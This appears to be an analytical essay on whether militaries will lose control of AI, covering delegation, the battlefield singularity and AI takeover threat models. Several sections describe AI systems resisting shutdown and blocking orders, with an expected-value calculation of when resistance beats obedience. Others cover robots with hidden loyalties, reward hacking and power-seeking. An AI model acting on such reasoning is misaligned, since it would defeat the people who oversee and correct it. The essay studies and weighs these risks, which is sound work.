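| What the army changes | What would keep every decision with a person |
|---|---|
| Number of operators | Three instead of one |
| Drones for each operator | Four instead of ten |
| Time for each decision | 12 seconds instead of 30 |
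| Time between a drone's decisions | Five minutes instead of two |

Cutting the time for each decision appears to be the smallest change of these options. The operator would remain in the loop for every shot, but would make up the missing 18 seconds by looking less carefully.

The calculation overstates how much one operator can do, because it assumes that requests arrive one at a time and evenly spaced. If four drones found targets at the same moment, the last would wait two minutes for an answer. The calculation also leaves out the effort of switching between drones. If switching doubled the time for each decision to a minute, one person could make only two of the ten decisions.

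One remedy is to hand some of the work to another person. Austen watched a simulation at the US Air Force's research laboratory in Ohio in which one person controlled four aircraft. Mark Draper, an adviser there, said that one operator could manage a dozen if they were only watching fixed targets and other people were viewing the video. If a target got into a truck and drove off, the system would pass that aircraft to another operator, who would return it when the chase was over. This works only if there are enough spare operators for all the targets that are moving at the same time.

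A shortage of operators is a poor argument for delegation when an air force has only a few expensive drones. The Air Force told Singer that an average of 68 people worked with each Predator, the large armed drone of those years, mostly on analysing what it filmed. Ten Predators would occupy 680 people, and an air force that can find 680 can surely find two more to approve the shots. The argument is stronger for large numbers of cheap drones. Ten thousand of them, with the same timings, would need 2,500 trained operators, all with working radio links. Extra staff also can't help when the link is down or the rocket is two seconds away.

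### Austen's thousand sensible decisions

Austen's article opens with an incident that newspapers reported as a small robot rebellion. In August 2010 US Navy operators lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, over Maryland. They had programmed it to return to its launch point if this happened, but it flew towards Washington instead. By the time they regained control half an hour later, it was a few miles from the White House and the military was readying fighter jets. The helicopter was unarmed, and it had gone off course because of a malfunction.

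Austen asked Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, what could go wrong with such machines on a larger scale. Dahm dismissed the idea of a takeover. He was afraid that the armed forces would hand important functions to machines and discover ten years later that the technology wasn't good enough.

Austen considered the opposite case, in which the machines are good enough. The armed forces might then make "a thousand well-intentioned decisions", each of which seemed sound, and find at the end that machines performed all the key functions and that people could no longer understand or control what was happening. The two men disagree about whether the machines will work, but in both scenarios people have stopped doing something and cannot readily start again. Dahm's discovery would be little more than an embarrassment if the Air Force could take its functions back in a week.

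Many decisions to automate can each be sound and still lead to a bad result, because an officer compares each proposal with how things stand that year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new piece of automation reduces the share of a battle a commander can follow by 2% of its current level. Nobody would turn down a faster missile defence over so small a loss. After 50 such decisions the commander follows 36% of the battle, and after 100 he follows 13%. The hundredth decision accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point of the total loss.

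Ellen Pawlikowski, the general who commanded the laboratory, told Austen that automation had to stop wherever having no human in the loop could lead to a bad decision. This safeguard is sensible and would block a proposal that was dangerous on its own, but it may fail in Austen's scenario, where no single proposal is dangerous.

David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University who studied how people and robots work together, had a different rule, the "smooth transfer of control". People can give up control of a task in a particular case as long as they always keep the means to take it back. The article adds that this becomes harder the more control they give up. Keeping people involved also seems hard to engineer. Bob Smith, an engineer at the laboratory, said his colleagues had expected the hard part to be making a vehicle act by itself, but found it harder to make the vehicle work well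 with a human involved.

### The premise that carries the most weight

Adams, Singer and Austen each supply parts of one argument. Set out in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Combat rewards forces that use more machines, and faster ones, than people can direct individually.
2. Where people cannot keep up or cannot get through, commanders will let the machines decide sooner than do without them.
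3. Each delegation that goes well makes the next one easier to accept.
4. Delegation is hard to reverse. (This premise carries the most weight.)
5. Officers judge each delegation separately, and nobody judges the total.

Therefore armed forces will go on delegating until they have formal authority over their machines and no effective control.

Suppose that delegation were easy to reverse and everything else on the list were true. A navy might switch its ships to Automatic during a missile attack and back to Semi-Automatic in the evening. Its commanders would lose control for an hour at a time, which could be very harmful, but the losses of control would not accumulate. An admiral who noticed that the navy had delegated too much could take some control back. If delegation can only increase, however, the admirals' caution would delay the loss of control but not prevent it.

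There are several reasons to think that delegation goes mostly one way. An air force that abolishes a post has to recruit and train people before it can bring the post back. After ten years, nobody in the unit has done the job by hand. Designers who don't expect a pilot leave out the cockpit. Austen mentions that governments build weapons to serve their aims, but that the aims then shift to suit the weapons, until the weapons are indispensable. A rival that still fights at machine speed would also make it dangerous to slow down.

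Singer and Austen offer little evidence for these reasons. Neither describes a case in which an armed force wanted a task back from a machine and could not get it. Austen does report that in 2007 the US Army sent its first armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq and soon pulled them from action, amid a story that one had pointed its guns at friendly troops. The manufacturer confirmed several malfunctions but said that nobody had been in danger. The Army could withdraw the robots easily because it had only just got them, and no unit had yet arranged its work around them. They were also remote-controlled, so soldiers had not delegated the decision to fire. The episode suggests that an army can withdraw such machines early on, but it doesn't show whether one could still do so after ten years of relying on them.

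In the ten-drone example, the army needs two more operators to take back the six delegated decisions. If it has kept two in training, with consoles and radio links, it can do so the same afternoon. If it let them go when the software proved reliable, it needs months, and it will probably notice the need in the middle of a battle. How easily the army can reverse a delegation therefore depends a good deal on what it chooses to keep in reserve. This fits Woods's rule, and it means the premise does not necessarily hold. The premise is still a fair guess about how armies behave, because in peacetime the two operators look idle to a budget office.

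The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Together they give grounds to expect more delegation, but delegation "until control is lost" requires the pressure to continue through every task that matters, and the pressures Singer describes vary from task to task. A ship's crew has seconds to deal with a missile, while a government usually has days or weeks to decide whether to fight at all, and doesn't need a remote link that an enemy could jam to make that decision. Someone who accepts all five premises could still expect people to run the war while machines run the missile defences, unless fast combat makes the slower decisions pointless. Several later writers thought this might happen, and used the word "singularity" for the moment when it would.

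### How "singularity" became a military word

Much of this writing uses an idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, known as the OODA loop. A side that completes the cycle faster can act again before its opponent has responded to the last move. If machines can shorten the cycle, both sides have a reason to use them, and people become the slowest part of the cycle.

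In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language sources for the think tank CNAS, Kania (2017) found that some writers in the People's Liberation Army expected combat to reach a point where the human mind could no longer keep pace. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in each decision during the fighting. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command.

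Part of the enthusiasm came from AlphaGo, a computer program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. The Chinese army held high-level seminars on what this meant, and influential strategists concluded that AI could take on an integral role in wartime decisions. Kania quotes a commentary that likens the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. Unlike a commander, though, a Go player can see every piece and plays by rules that stay the same, and a program can practise by playing the real game millions of times. Kania detected "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in some of what she read, but also found other Chinese writers warning that AI was not all-powerful.

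Kania also doubted that the Chinese army agreed on any of this, and she thought its command habits could make delegation to machines either more or less likely. Chinese commanders tend to keep authority at the top, and when information technology reached them, many used it to bypass the ranks in between and direct small units themselves. Generals who distrust their lieutenants might welcome a machine that replaces the lieutenants' judgement, or they might refuse to delegate to the machine as well. The ruling Communist Party also had reason to be cautious, since the technology company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party. Kania considered a quick move to full autonomy unlikely. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a later American study, reports that most Chinese writers expect people to stay in command, above all at the strategic level.

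American writers described nearly the same idea as "hyperwar". In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, in real time and without waiting for human decisions. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes the article's definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from their later writing, Husain and Allen identify the speed of action and the number of simultaneous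 actions as the two new features.

Adams described something very similar 16 years earlier and dreaded it. In a 2021 talk summarized by SMA, a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts, Allen expected the time needed to get through the loop to fall almost to zero, and his response was to urge American leaders to make moving through it quickly central to their strategy. Husain's company sold AI, so he had a commercial interest in people believing him. But Allen's advice also illustrates the argument, because he was a general who thought speed would push people out of most decisions and recommended it anyway, as Singer predicted.

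Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Kania's study, brought the two terms together for a wider public. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) expects AI to make the battlefield faster, more transparent and more lethal. He writes that it could change tactics so much that people cannot keep up, which he calls a "singularity" in warfare. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her podcast interview with Scharre describes the battlefield singularity as a tipping point after which wars might start or spread too fast for anyone to stop them. Scharre thinks competition pushes armed forces to take people out of the loop, whether or not they want to. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how America should respond if its rivals adopt machines that decide faster but badly.

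### Why the machines need not be clever

Work's question applies even if the machines are stupid. Good and Vinge's argument requires superhuman intelligence, because in it the machines win by outthinking people. On the battlefield, a machine can win by acting sooner. Suppose one side waits 30 seconds for a person to approve each action and the other side's software takes one second. The second side can act 30 times before the first acts once, so it could win even if its software chose actions less well than a person would.

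Bad decisions are more dangerous in war than this suggests, since a fast machine that makes them may shoot its own side. Speed is an advantage only if the decisions are good enough, and how good they must be depends on the task. The standard for stopping a mortar round is low. C-RAM, which hit about 70% of incoming rounds by Austen's account, does a job that no human can, although it can do nothing else.

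The staffing formula supports the same point about numbers. It includes the number of drones, how often each one needs a decision, and how long a person takes to decide, but not how intelligent the drones are. A drone that asks for permission every two minutes takes up the same amount of its operator's time however intelligent it is. A more intelligent drone might even take up less, by discarding obvious mistakes before asking.

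Complexity doesn't require intelligence either. In his 2000 article, Adams described an experiment by the researcher Craig Reynolds, who simulated birds on a computer and gave each bird three rules: keep your distance from anything nearby, match the speed and direction of your neighbours, and head for the middle of the group around you. The birds started at random positions, then gathered into a flock and flowed around obstacles, although they had no leader and no rule about forming one. Adams used this to show that order can arise without a commander. It also shows that a group of very simple machines can behave in ways that are hard to predict from their instructions.

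The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of drones. Among n drones there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten drones make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make nearly half a million. If any two can affect each other, a person who understands each drone perfectly may still be unable to predict what a thousand will do together. Enemy drones make prediction even harder because their rules are secret.

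Kania explicitly uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, software that does particular tasks such as recognizing images. The battlefield singularity doesn't require machines that improve themselves or progress that accelerates without limit. Human reactions stay about as fast as they have always been while engineers make machines quicker, so machines eventually become faster than people, at different dates for different tasks. This happened years ago for shooting down mortar rounds, and in that sense "singularity" is too dramatic a word for a change that has already occurred in some tasks.

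The loss of human control in war would deserve to be called a singularity if it spread from the shooting to the decisions around it. Adams thought that it would, and that the whole process would leave human space. The Chinese writers in Kania's study reserved planning and command for people, but a plan gives control only if the planner can foresee roughly what it will lead to, or can change it in time. In an ordinary campaign, a general who sees the first day go wrong can issue new orders for the second. If a battle between two swarms is over in ten minutes, the general has no time to do this and contributes only the instructions given beforehand, which were written by people who had not seen the enemy swarm's instructions.

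## The argument that machines could take over through the armed forces

The general watching the two swarms has lost control, but no machine has tried to take it. Other writers have asked how the people military power is supposed to serve might lose control of it. A machine might seize it for its own purposes. States might come to depend on machines for force until they no longer had to answer to anyone. Or a few people might use obedient machines to rule everyone else. Only the first would be a machine takeover, but most people could end up equally powerless in all three cases.

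### A machine with goals of its own

The usual explanation of why a machine might seek power without being told to comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that even a machine with harmless goals may behave harmfully, because some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine that is switched off can't achieve anything, and one with more computers, money or electricity can usually achieve more. Omohundro therefore expected advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if they had no fear of death or love of power. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

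Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so engineers could try to counteract them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the worry therefore often depends on a second claim, that it is hard to make sure such tendencies are gone before a system goes into use.

To see how the incentive works, suppose that a navy gives a system the single goal of getting supply ships across an ocean. With the system running, 95% of the ships arrive. With people doing the job, 80% do. The navy decides to switch the system off. Judged only by ships, this is a loss, so the system has a reason to prevent it. But if the navy caught the system blocking its orders, it might rip out half the network, and then only 50% of the ships would arrive. If q is the chance of getting caught, the percentage of ships the system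 can expect to get through by resisting is

95(1 − q) + 50q = 95 − 45q

This is more than 80 only if q is below one third. A system that cared only about ships would therefore obey as long as it thought the navy had more than a one-in-three chance of catching it. Its obedience would not show that it was safe, because it might resist later, once it ran more of the network and was less likely to be caught.

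Eshelman and Derrick (2015), in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, brought Omohundro's idea to military readers through the US journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They wrote about "goal-driven agents", which work without direct human guidance and use sensors to perceive their surroundings and effectors to act on them. A military network can supply many sensors and effectors. Eshelman and Derrick found it hard to name any defence function, plan or asset that information technology did not affect. They also thought US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, was preparing for human hackers and not for artificial agents.

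They sorted Omohundro's drives into four and gave examples of each:

| Drive | What the machine tends to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Improve how it computes and acts | Shut down a power grid that it can spare but people need |
| Avoiding loss of resources | Stop others from taking what it has | Lock and monitor the barriers around its servers |
| Acquiring resources | Explore, trade or steal | Manipulate financial markets to pay for satellite bandwidth |
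| Increasing utility | Search for new ways to reach its goal | Run simulations to find the best approach |

None of these examples involves a weapon, and the machine that shuts down the power grid is only tidying up.

Their historical cases are less convincing. They list computer worms such as "I Love You" (2000) and Code Red (2001), along with Heartbleed, a security flaw disclosed in 2014. People wrote the worms, and Heartbleed was a programming mistake with no goal. Such cases show that software can do a lot of damage without hostile feelings, but not that it will develop aims its makers did not intend. Eshelman and Derrick accepted that machines might never become so capable, and asked only for a Defense Department working group and research into building ethics into machines.

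There is better evidence that machines can learn the wrong goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program whose trainers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. The program put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. An air-defence program that earned points for having no unanswered contacts on its screen could similarly switch off the radar. Another program was supposed to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

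The whole argument for this kind of takeover has six steps:

1. Armed forces adopt capable systems that pursue goals over time.
2. At least one system has goals that its operators did not intend, and nobody notices.
3. Staying on and gaining resources would serve those goals.
4. The system pursues these things even at great cost to people.
5. Military networks give it the means, by letting it use weapons or block orders.
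6. People cannot take control back.

The argument is weakest at the fourth step. Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but says this doesn't show that machines would pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The ship system in the example had no other goal. If it also gave high weight to obeying officers, it might not resist them for the sake of 15 extra ships in every hundred.

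Some people who think the incentive is real concede much of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's objection that randomly chosen desires would only bias a machine towards such behaviour. The paper maintains that the incentive points in that direction, but grants that we have "an incentive, not a prediction" as long as we don't know its size.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible reasons, which suggests that it understood what people want. But a good answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do while running a network. Thorstad's argument is also stronger against the claim that most advanced machines would seek power than against the claim that one of them might. Few people want to rule the world, as Thorstad notes, but several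 have tried.

### States that no longer need their people

People could also lose power without any machine trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. A state that needed motivated soldiers from the general population had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

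Soldiers and police officers connect a government to its people in two ways. If the government treats the population they come from too badly, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, alone or as a group. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both connections and make surveillance good enough to stop a protest before it puts any pressure on the government.

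People could lose control of their government without any machine rebelling. Each machine might do what its operators asked while the government as a whole became less and less responsive to people. In the milder version, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on machines for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. In the worse version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

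Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can create a new dependence. Suppose that machines take most jobs and the government taxes their owners to pay everybody an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on taxing their earnings. The government would gain power over its citizens as they lost influence over it.

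The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Governments answer to people partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. Machines come to provide most of these things.
3. Governments then have less reason to satisfy people, and people have less power to make them.
4. People do not use their remaining influence to stop the process while they still can.

The last step of this argument is the most doubtful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. In the early years, a parliament could still refuse to pay for robot police, and human officers would still be there to carry out its decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect parliament to hesitate to refuse, because the machines bring benefits and rival states will be using them. These are reasons to expect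 delay, but people can also change their minds when they see the results.

The claim that governments serve people because they need them is also only partly true. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight, yet elected governments often treat them well because they vote. Many democracies have ended conscription without taking away anybody's vote. However, votes have an effect only if officials and soldiers act on the result, and every army so far, including small professional ones, has consisted of people who can refuse orders.

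The military theorist Ben Zweibelson describes a similar drift within war itself. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) takes its title from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to computers like slow whale song. Zweibelson expects people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and then "behind" it, unable to keep up with the machines. In the end they would be "under" the loop, with something more intelligent making every important decision for them.

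Zweibelson also sorts people by whether they are willing to work with the machines and whether they are "witting", meaning they understand what the machines are doing. Success in battle makes soldiers more willing, but as the machines improve, soldiers gradually stop understanding the decisions they take part in. They end up willing and unwitting, and this condition is stable because people who are pleased with the results have little reason to ask for control back.

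Zweibelson tentatively predicted that this loss of understanding would come between 2040 and 2080, and that a superior intelligence would begin to rule between 2075 and 2100. The dates came from surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reported years earlier. AI has since advanced much faster than Zweibelson expected, so the order of events is more useful than the dates.

Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, places a "singleton" at the end of this process. This is Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes the highest decisions for the whole of civilization. Zweibelson imagines the United States, Israel and China all close to building a superintelligent singleton. The winner would hand over control "wittingly or unwittingly" to its own machine. The machine might persuade the others to give up, or it might start a nuclear war to get rid of its rivals. It might also end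 war. In one version, people believe they still control their own security, but they have only formal authority and no effective control.

If people later wanted control back and the singleton refused, the handover would have become a takeover. Zweibelson's scenario depends on something like Good's intelligence explosion, and on governments failing to agree on a ban. He calls an alliance against singletons the most far-fetched of his scenarios because humanity has never prevented such a technology. Yet he writes in *Whale Songs* that peace movements and international programmes led many countries that could have pursued nuclear weapons to hold off.

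### A few rulers with obedient machines

Seizing a country by force has always required many people to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to that leader. Developers of military robots could give them a secret loyalty, so that the robots passed every test but later obeyed somebody else. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist.

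A rough calculation shows how a large staff makes a plot harder to keep secret. According to Air Force figures reported by Singer, ten Predator drones occupied about 680 people. If plotters needed the help of all 680, and each had a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that nobody would expose it is 0.99 to the power of 680, or about one in a thousand. With a staff of ten, the chance is about 90%. Real plotters would tell as few people as possible and choose them carefully, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is too low. Even so, an air force that needs fewer people has fewer who could expose a plot.

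As a chain, the argument is as follows:

1. People who might refuse or talk are a major obstacle to seizing power by force.
2. Armed forces replace most of those people with machines.
3. A small group gains sole command of enough of the machines.
4. The machines obey unlawful orders.
5. Nobody else has the force to stop them.

The third step looks the hardest, because several people usually have a say in how an armed force buys and commands its weapons. A government could buy machines from competing suppliers, require several officials to approve their use inside the country, and have outsiders look for secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend precautions of this sort. They would work better against a rogue general or company than against a sitting president, who may be in charge of the precautions.

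In this case, the machines obey their masters, who can still direct and stop them, so the machines have not taken over. But everyone else loses control of the government, and there are no longer any soldiers who might take their side.

Engineers who make machines perfectly obedient would therefore prevent one danger and make another worse. The navy in the shipping example wants a system that always accepts an order to shut down, while citizens who fear a coup want machines that refuse to fire on a parliament. A machine could in principle do both, since refusing to attack is different from refusing to stop. But somebody would have to decide which orders it could refuse, and it would have to recognize them in the confusion of a crisis.

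A coup could also lead to a takeover by machines. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would make it much easier for machines with their own goals to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the machines and could not easily use people to keep them in check. The reader adds that if the machines conquered a country and then handed it to the person who had asked for it, this would at least suggest that they were doing what people told them.

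### What weapons add

Armed forces could add to the danger from advanced AI by connecting software to weapons. A hostile system that got into a network linking them could use those weapons without having to build an army. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* describes American plans, as of about 2023, for a network called JADC2 that would link sensors, computers and weapons across all the services. In a test in August 2020, sensors tracked simulated enemy forces in Arizona, and computers in Washington state processed the data and sent firing instructions to artillery back in Arizona. The whole sequence reportedly took less than 20 seconds.

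The Nation warns that the network could eventually give computers significant control over nuclear weapons. It cites a 2020 interview in which General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that JADC2 and the nuclear command system were "intertwined" and had to inform each other. Two systems can exchange information without either controlling the other, so Hyten's remark does not amount to a plan to let computers launch missiles. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, strongly favoured military AI except in nuclear command, which he called "the ultimate human decision".

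Armies also want weapons with some of the qualities that Omohundro warned about. A good combat drone avoids destruction, hides from the enemy, keeps going when its radio is jammed, and ignores false orders to turn back. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson quotes the scholar Giampiero Giacomello, who thinks that autonomous weapons must have the instruction "accomplish the mission, no matter what" at their core, and that they might go on fighting after humanity was gone. Engineers could try to remove any tendency to resist shutdown from a civilian system, but they have to make a weapon resist the enemy's attempts to shut it down and accept their own side's, while the enemy tries to make the two look alike.

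A sufficiently capable system might not need an army. Zweibelson's singleton could rule by persuasion, and the system in Eshelman and Derrick's example could raise money on the financial markets, which it might use to hire people. Keeping AI out of weapons would then offer little protection. This objection is good if the machine is vastly more capable than people, but less convincing if it is only somewhat cleverer than its operators. Such a machine might fail to gain power by persuasion but could do great harm with a fleet of armed drones that was already on the network.

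Such a machine would also have to overcome human soldiers. Even if it had tricked its way into running the banks and the power stations, a government could still send troops to the data centre to cut the cables. But if the government had replaced those troops with robots on the same network, the machine could block the order to send them.

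## The argument that commanders will keep control

Someone would have to order those troops replaced, and sceptics doubt that sensible commanders would want to. They argue that armed forces need predictable weapons, that machines cannot decide what is worth doing, that war produces too little data for machines to learn from, and that similar forecasts have failed before.

Some of the sceptics' arguments support only the weaker conclusion that people will still matter in war, not the stronger one that they will control how it turns out. People's skill and choices can affect who wins without controlling the outcome, just as a goalkeeper affects the score of a football match without controlling it.

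### An unpredictable weapon is a bad weapon

Governments fight for particular aims, such as a border or their own survival, and armed forces exist to achieve those aims. A weapon that destroys fifty enemy aircraft and one neutral airliner may prevent the government from achieving its aim. So a general with no moral objection to robots can still want strict limits on them.

Even a small error rate adds up. Suppose that an automatic air-defence system mistakes an airliner for a bomber once in every thousand engagements. Over 200 engagements, the chance of at least one such mistake is

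1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. In a limited war, that mistake might bring a neutral country in on the other side. A commander might prefer to have a person approve each shot, even if this lets more bombers through. People make the same mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so their approval helps only if they catch more errors than they add.

Commanders also have to answer for the result. Jon Lindsay, a researcher at Georgia Tech, points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) that officers press their subordinates to justify decisions, and that controversial ones may end in a court martial. The US Army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, according to the Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*, so the decision remains the commander's own. (C-RAM, which fires without a human command, seems to be an exception.)

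Fear of hackers is another motive for keeping control. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015), an article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes a "cyber-autonomy paradox". The better the enemy is at breaking into computers, the more likely an autonomous weapon is to become a liability, because nobody is on board to notice that something is wrong. Headquarters may not notice either, since a hijacked machine can send false reports that all is well.

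Lindsay adds that even a reliable robot army might fail politically. War is partly a test of how much each side is willing to suffer. A state that sends only robots shows that it can kill, but not that it would accept deaths among its own people. The enemy may therefore doubt the state's resolve and test it by attacking civilians or dragging out the war.

These are good reasons for commanders to limit machines they distrust. They are much weaker reasons to limit machines that have earned trust, and Austen thought humans would lose control through those machines. The reasons also weaken as the stakes rise. If the slower air defence would let through bombers that destroy the capital, an 18% risk of offending a neutral country looks acceptable. So commanders may keep the limits in small wars and drop them in the largest ones, where losing control would do the most harm.

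*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in general. Rong and Hu are professors at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng was the chief designer of the Chinese army's first large computer wargaming system. They think that refusing to let AGI fire would greatly weaken its power to deter an enemy, while letting it fire would put human lives under a machine's control. They insist on human control, but wonder whether people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves.

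Officers answer for defeats as well as accidents, so the same self-interest can push them to rely on machines. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), a paper on decision-making by teams of people and machines, calls the growing use of such teams "inevitable, necessary, and desirable".

### Machines predict and people judge

A second argument comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), Lindsay and Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto, argue that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognizing a tank in a photograph or forecasting where it will go. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result is worth. In Lindsay's example, a weather program can give the chance of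 rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

Machine learning has made prediction easier. On this argument, that makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because they are used together with prediction, just as people want more butter when bread becomes cheaper and they buy more of it.

To see what judgement adds, suppose that software examines a truck and gives a probability p that it is carrying missiles and not refugees. Let B be the benefit of destroying the missiles and C the harm of killing the refugees. Leaving the law aside, a strike does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

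p > C/(B + C)

If the harm (C) is nine times the benefit (B), the software must be at least 90% sure. If the two are equal, 50% is enough. Better software improves the probability estimate (p), but a photograph of the truck can't show B or C, so somebody has to choose them. If the software can check thousands of trucks where analysts once checked dozens, that choice comes up far more often.

Goldfarb and Lindsay support their case with history. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of it, describes how engines and long-range guns automated action, and how electronics later automated much of the observing. Each change created more work elsewhere, and armies ended up with bigger headquarters and better-educated staff. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to have the same effect. A future corporal would have to understand local politics, judge whether the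 data behind a prediction were reliable, and reprogram the system when it met something new.

They do not claim that machines will replace nobody. What they expect depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (mistakes in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

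Their own essay offers part of a reply. They accept that if people can state their judgement precisely in advance, a machine can apply it to many cases, and power then tends to collect at the top. In the truck example, a general could set the threshold at 90% once and leave the rest to the software. If it struck 1,000 trucks that each had exactly a 90% chance of carrying missiles, about 100 would be full of refugees. The general's judgement would matter more than any pilot's ever has. Yet nobody would have considered any of those hundred trucks, and if the software overestimated the odds on some new road, people might not find out until after the strikes.

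Goldfarb and Lindsay answer that most situations in war are too varied for anyone to state the judgement in advance. This was more convincing in 2020, when a machine generally needed an exact rule or a score to maximize. By late 2026, a language model given a commander's intentions in ordinary English can apply them to a case that nobody had listed. It may not apply them as the commander would, but stating the judgement in advance is now much easier in practice. Progress in AI does not weaken the other half of their argument, because a more capable machine still can't determine what a government ought to want.

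People can also hand judgement over to machines without deciding to. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgement "deeper into the system". A language model that drafts a commander's options has already made some of the judgements, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that this can erode human deliberation. Under a test proposed in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), human judgement is not doing what its defenders wanted from it if neither the developers' nor the commanders' intentions can explain a particular outcome. The paper suggests that AI agents that combine battlefield data and manage the fighting would fail this test.

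Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war, but also to make the outcome harder for anybody to control. If an army depends on human judgement, its enemy has reason to attack that judgement with disinformation, subversion and moral controversy. They also expect wars that rely on AI to drag on and end less decisively.

### War supplies little data and keeps changing

Lindsay's 2023 article explains why AI might do well in business and badly in battle. Companies work within laws, technical standards and fairly stable expectations, which produce the data and agreed goals that AI needs. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak. Lindsay takes eight conditions for AI to work well from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that war meets few of them.

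| Machine learning works best when | Lindsay's view of war |
|---|---|
| Clear inputs lead to clear outputs | Rare, because hundreds of factors interact |
| There are large sets of examples | Each war is unique, though exercises can supply some examples |
| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are ambiguous, disputed and changing |
| The task needs no long reasoning from common sense | Most command decisions need it |
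| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders have to justify what they do |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, but not for nuclear weapons or hostage rescues |
| The task changes slowly | Change is constant |
| The task needs no physical skill | Fighting is close to athletic, and even staff work is tiring |

If AI speeds up war, as its enthusiasts expect, its task will also change faster, which will make it perform worse.

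Lindsay's main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the project because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. The programmers would have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys were like, and could not test the system realistically before it was needed. Other military software had become reliable because programmers fixed it while it was in use, even flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A battle against nuclear missiles would last 30 to 90 minutes, which left no time to fix the software.

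Lindsay concludes from this that armies made up entirely of robots "may be simply impossible". He expects automation to succeed mainly in the military work that is most like office work.

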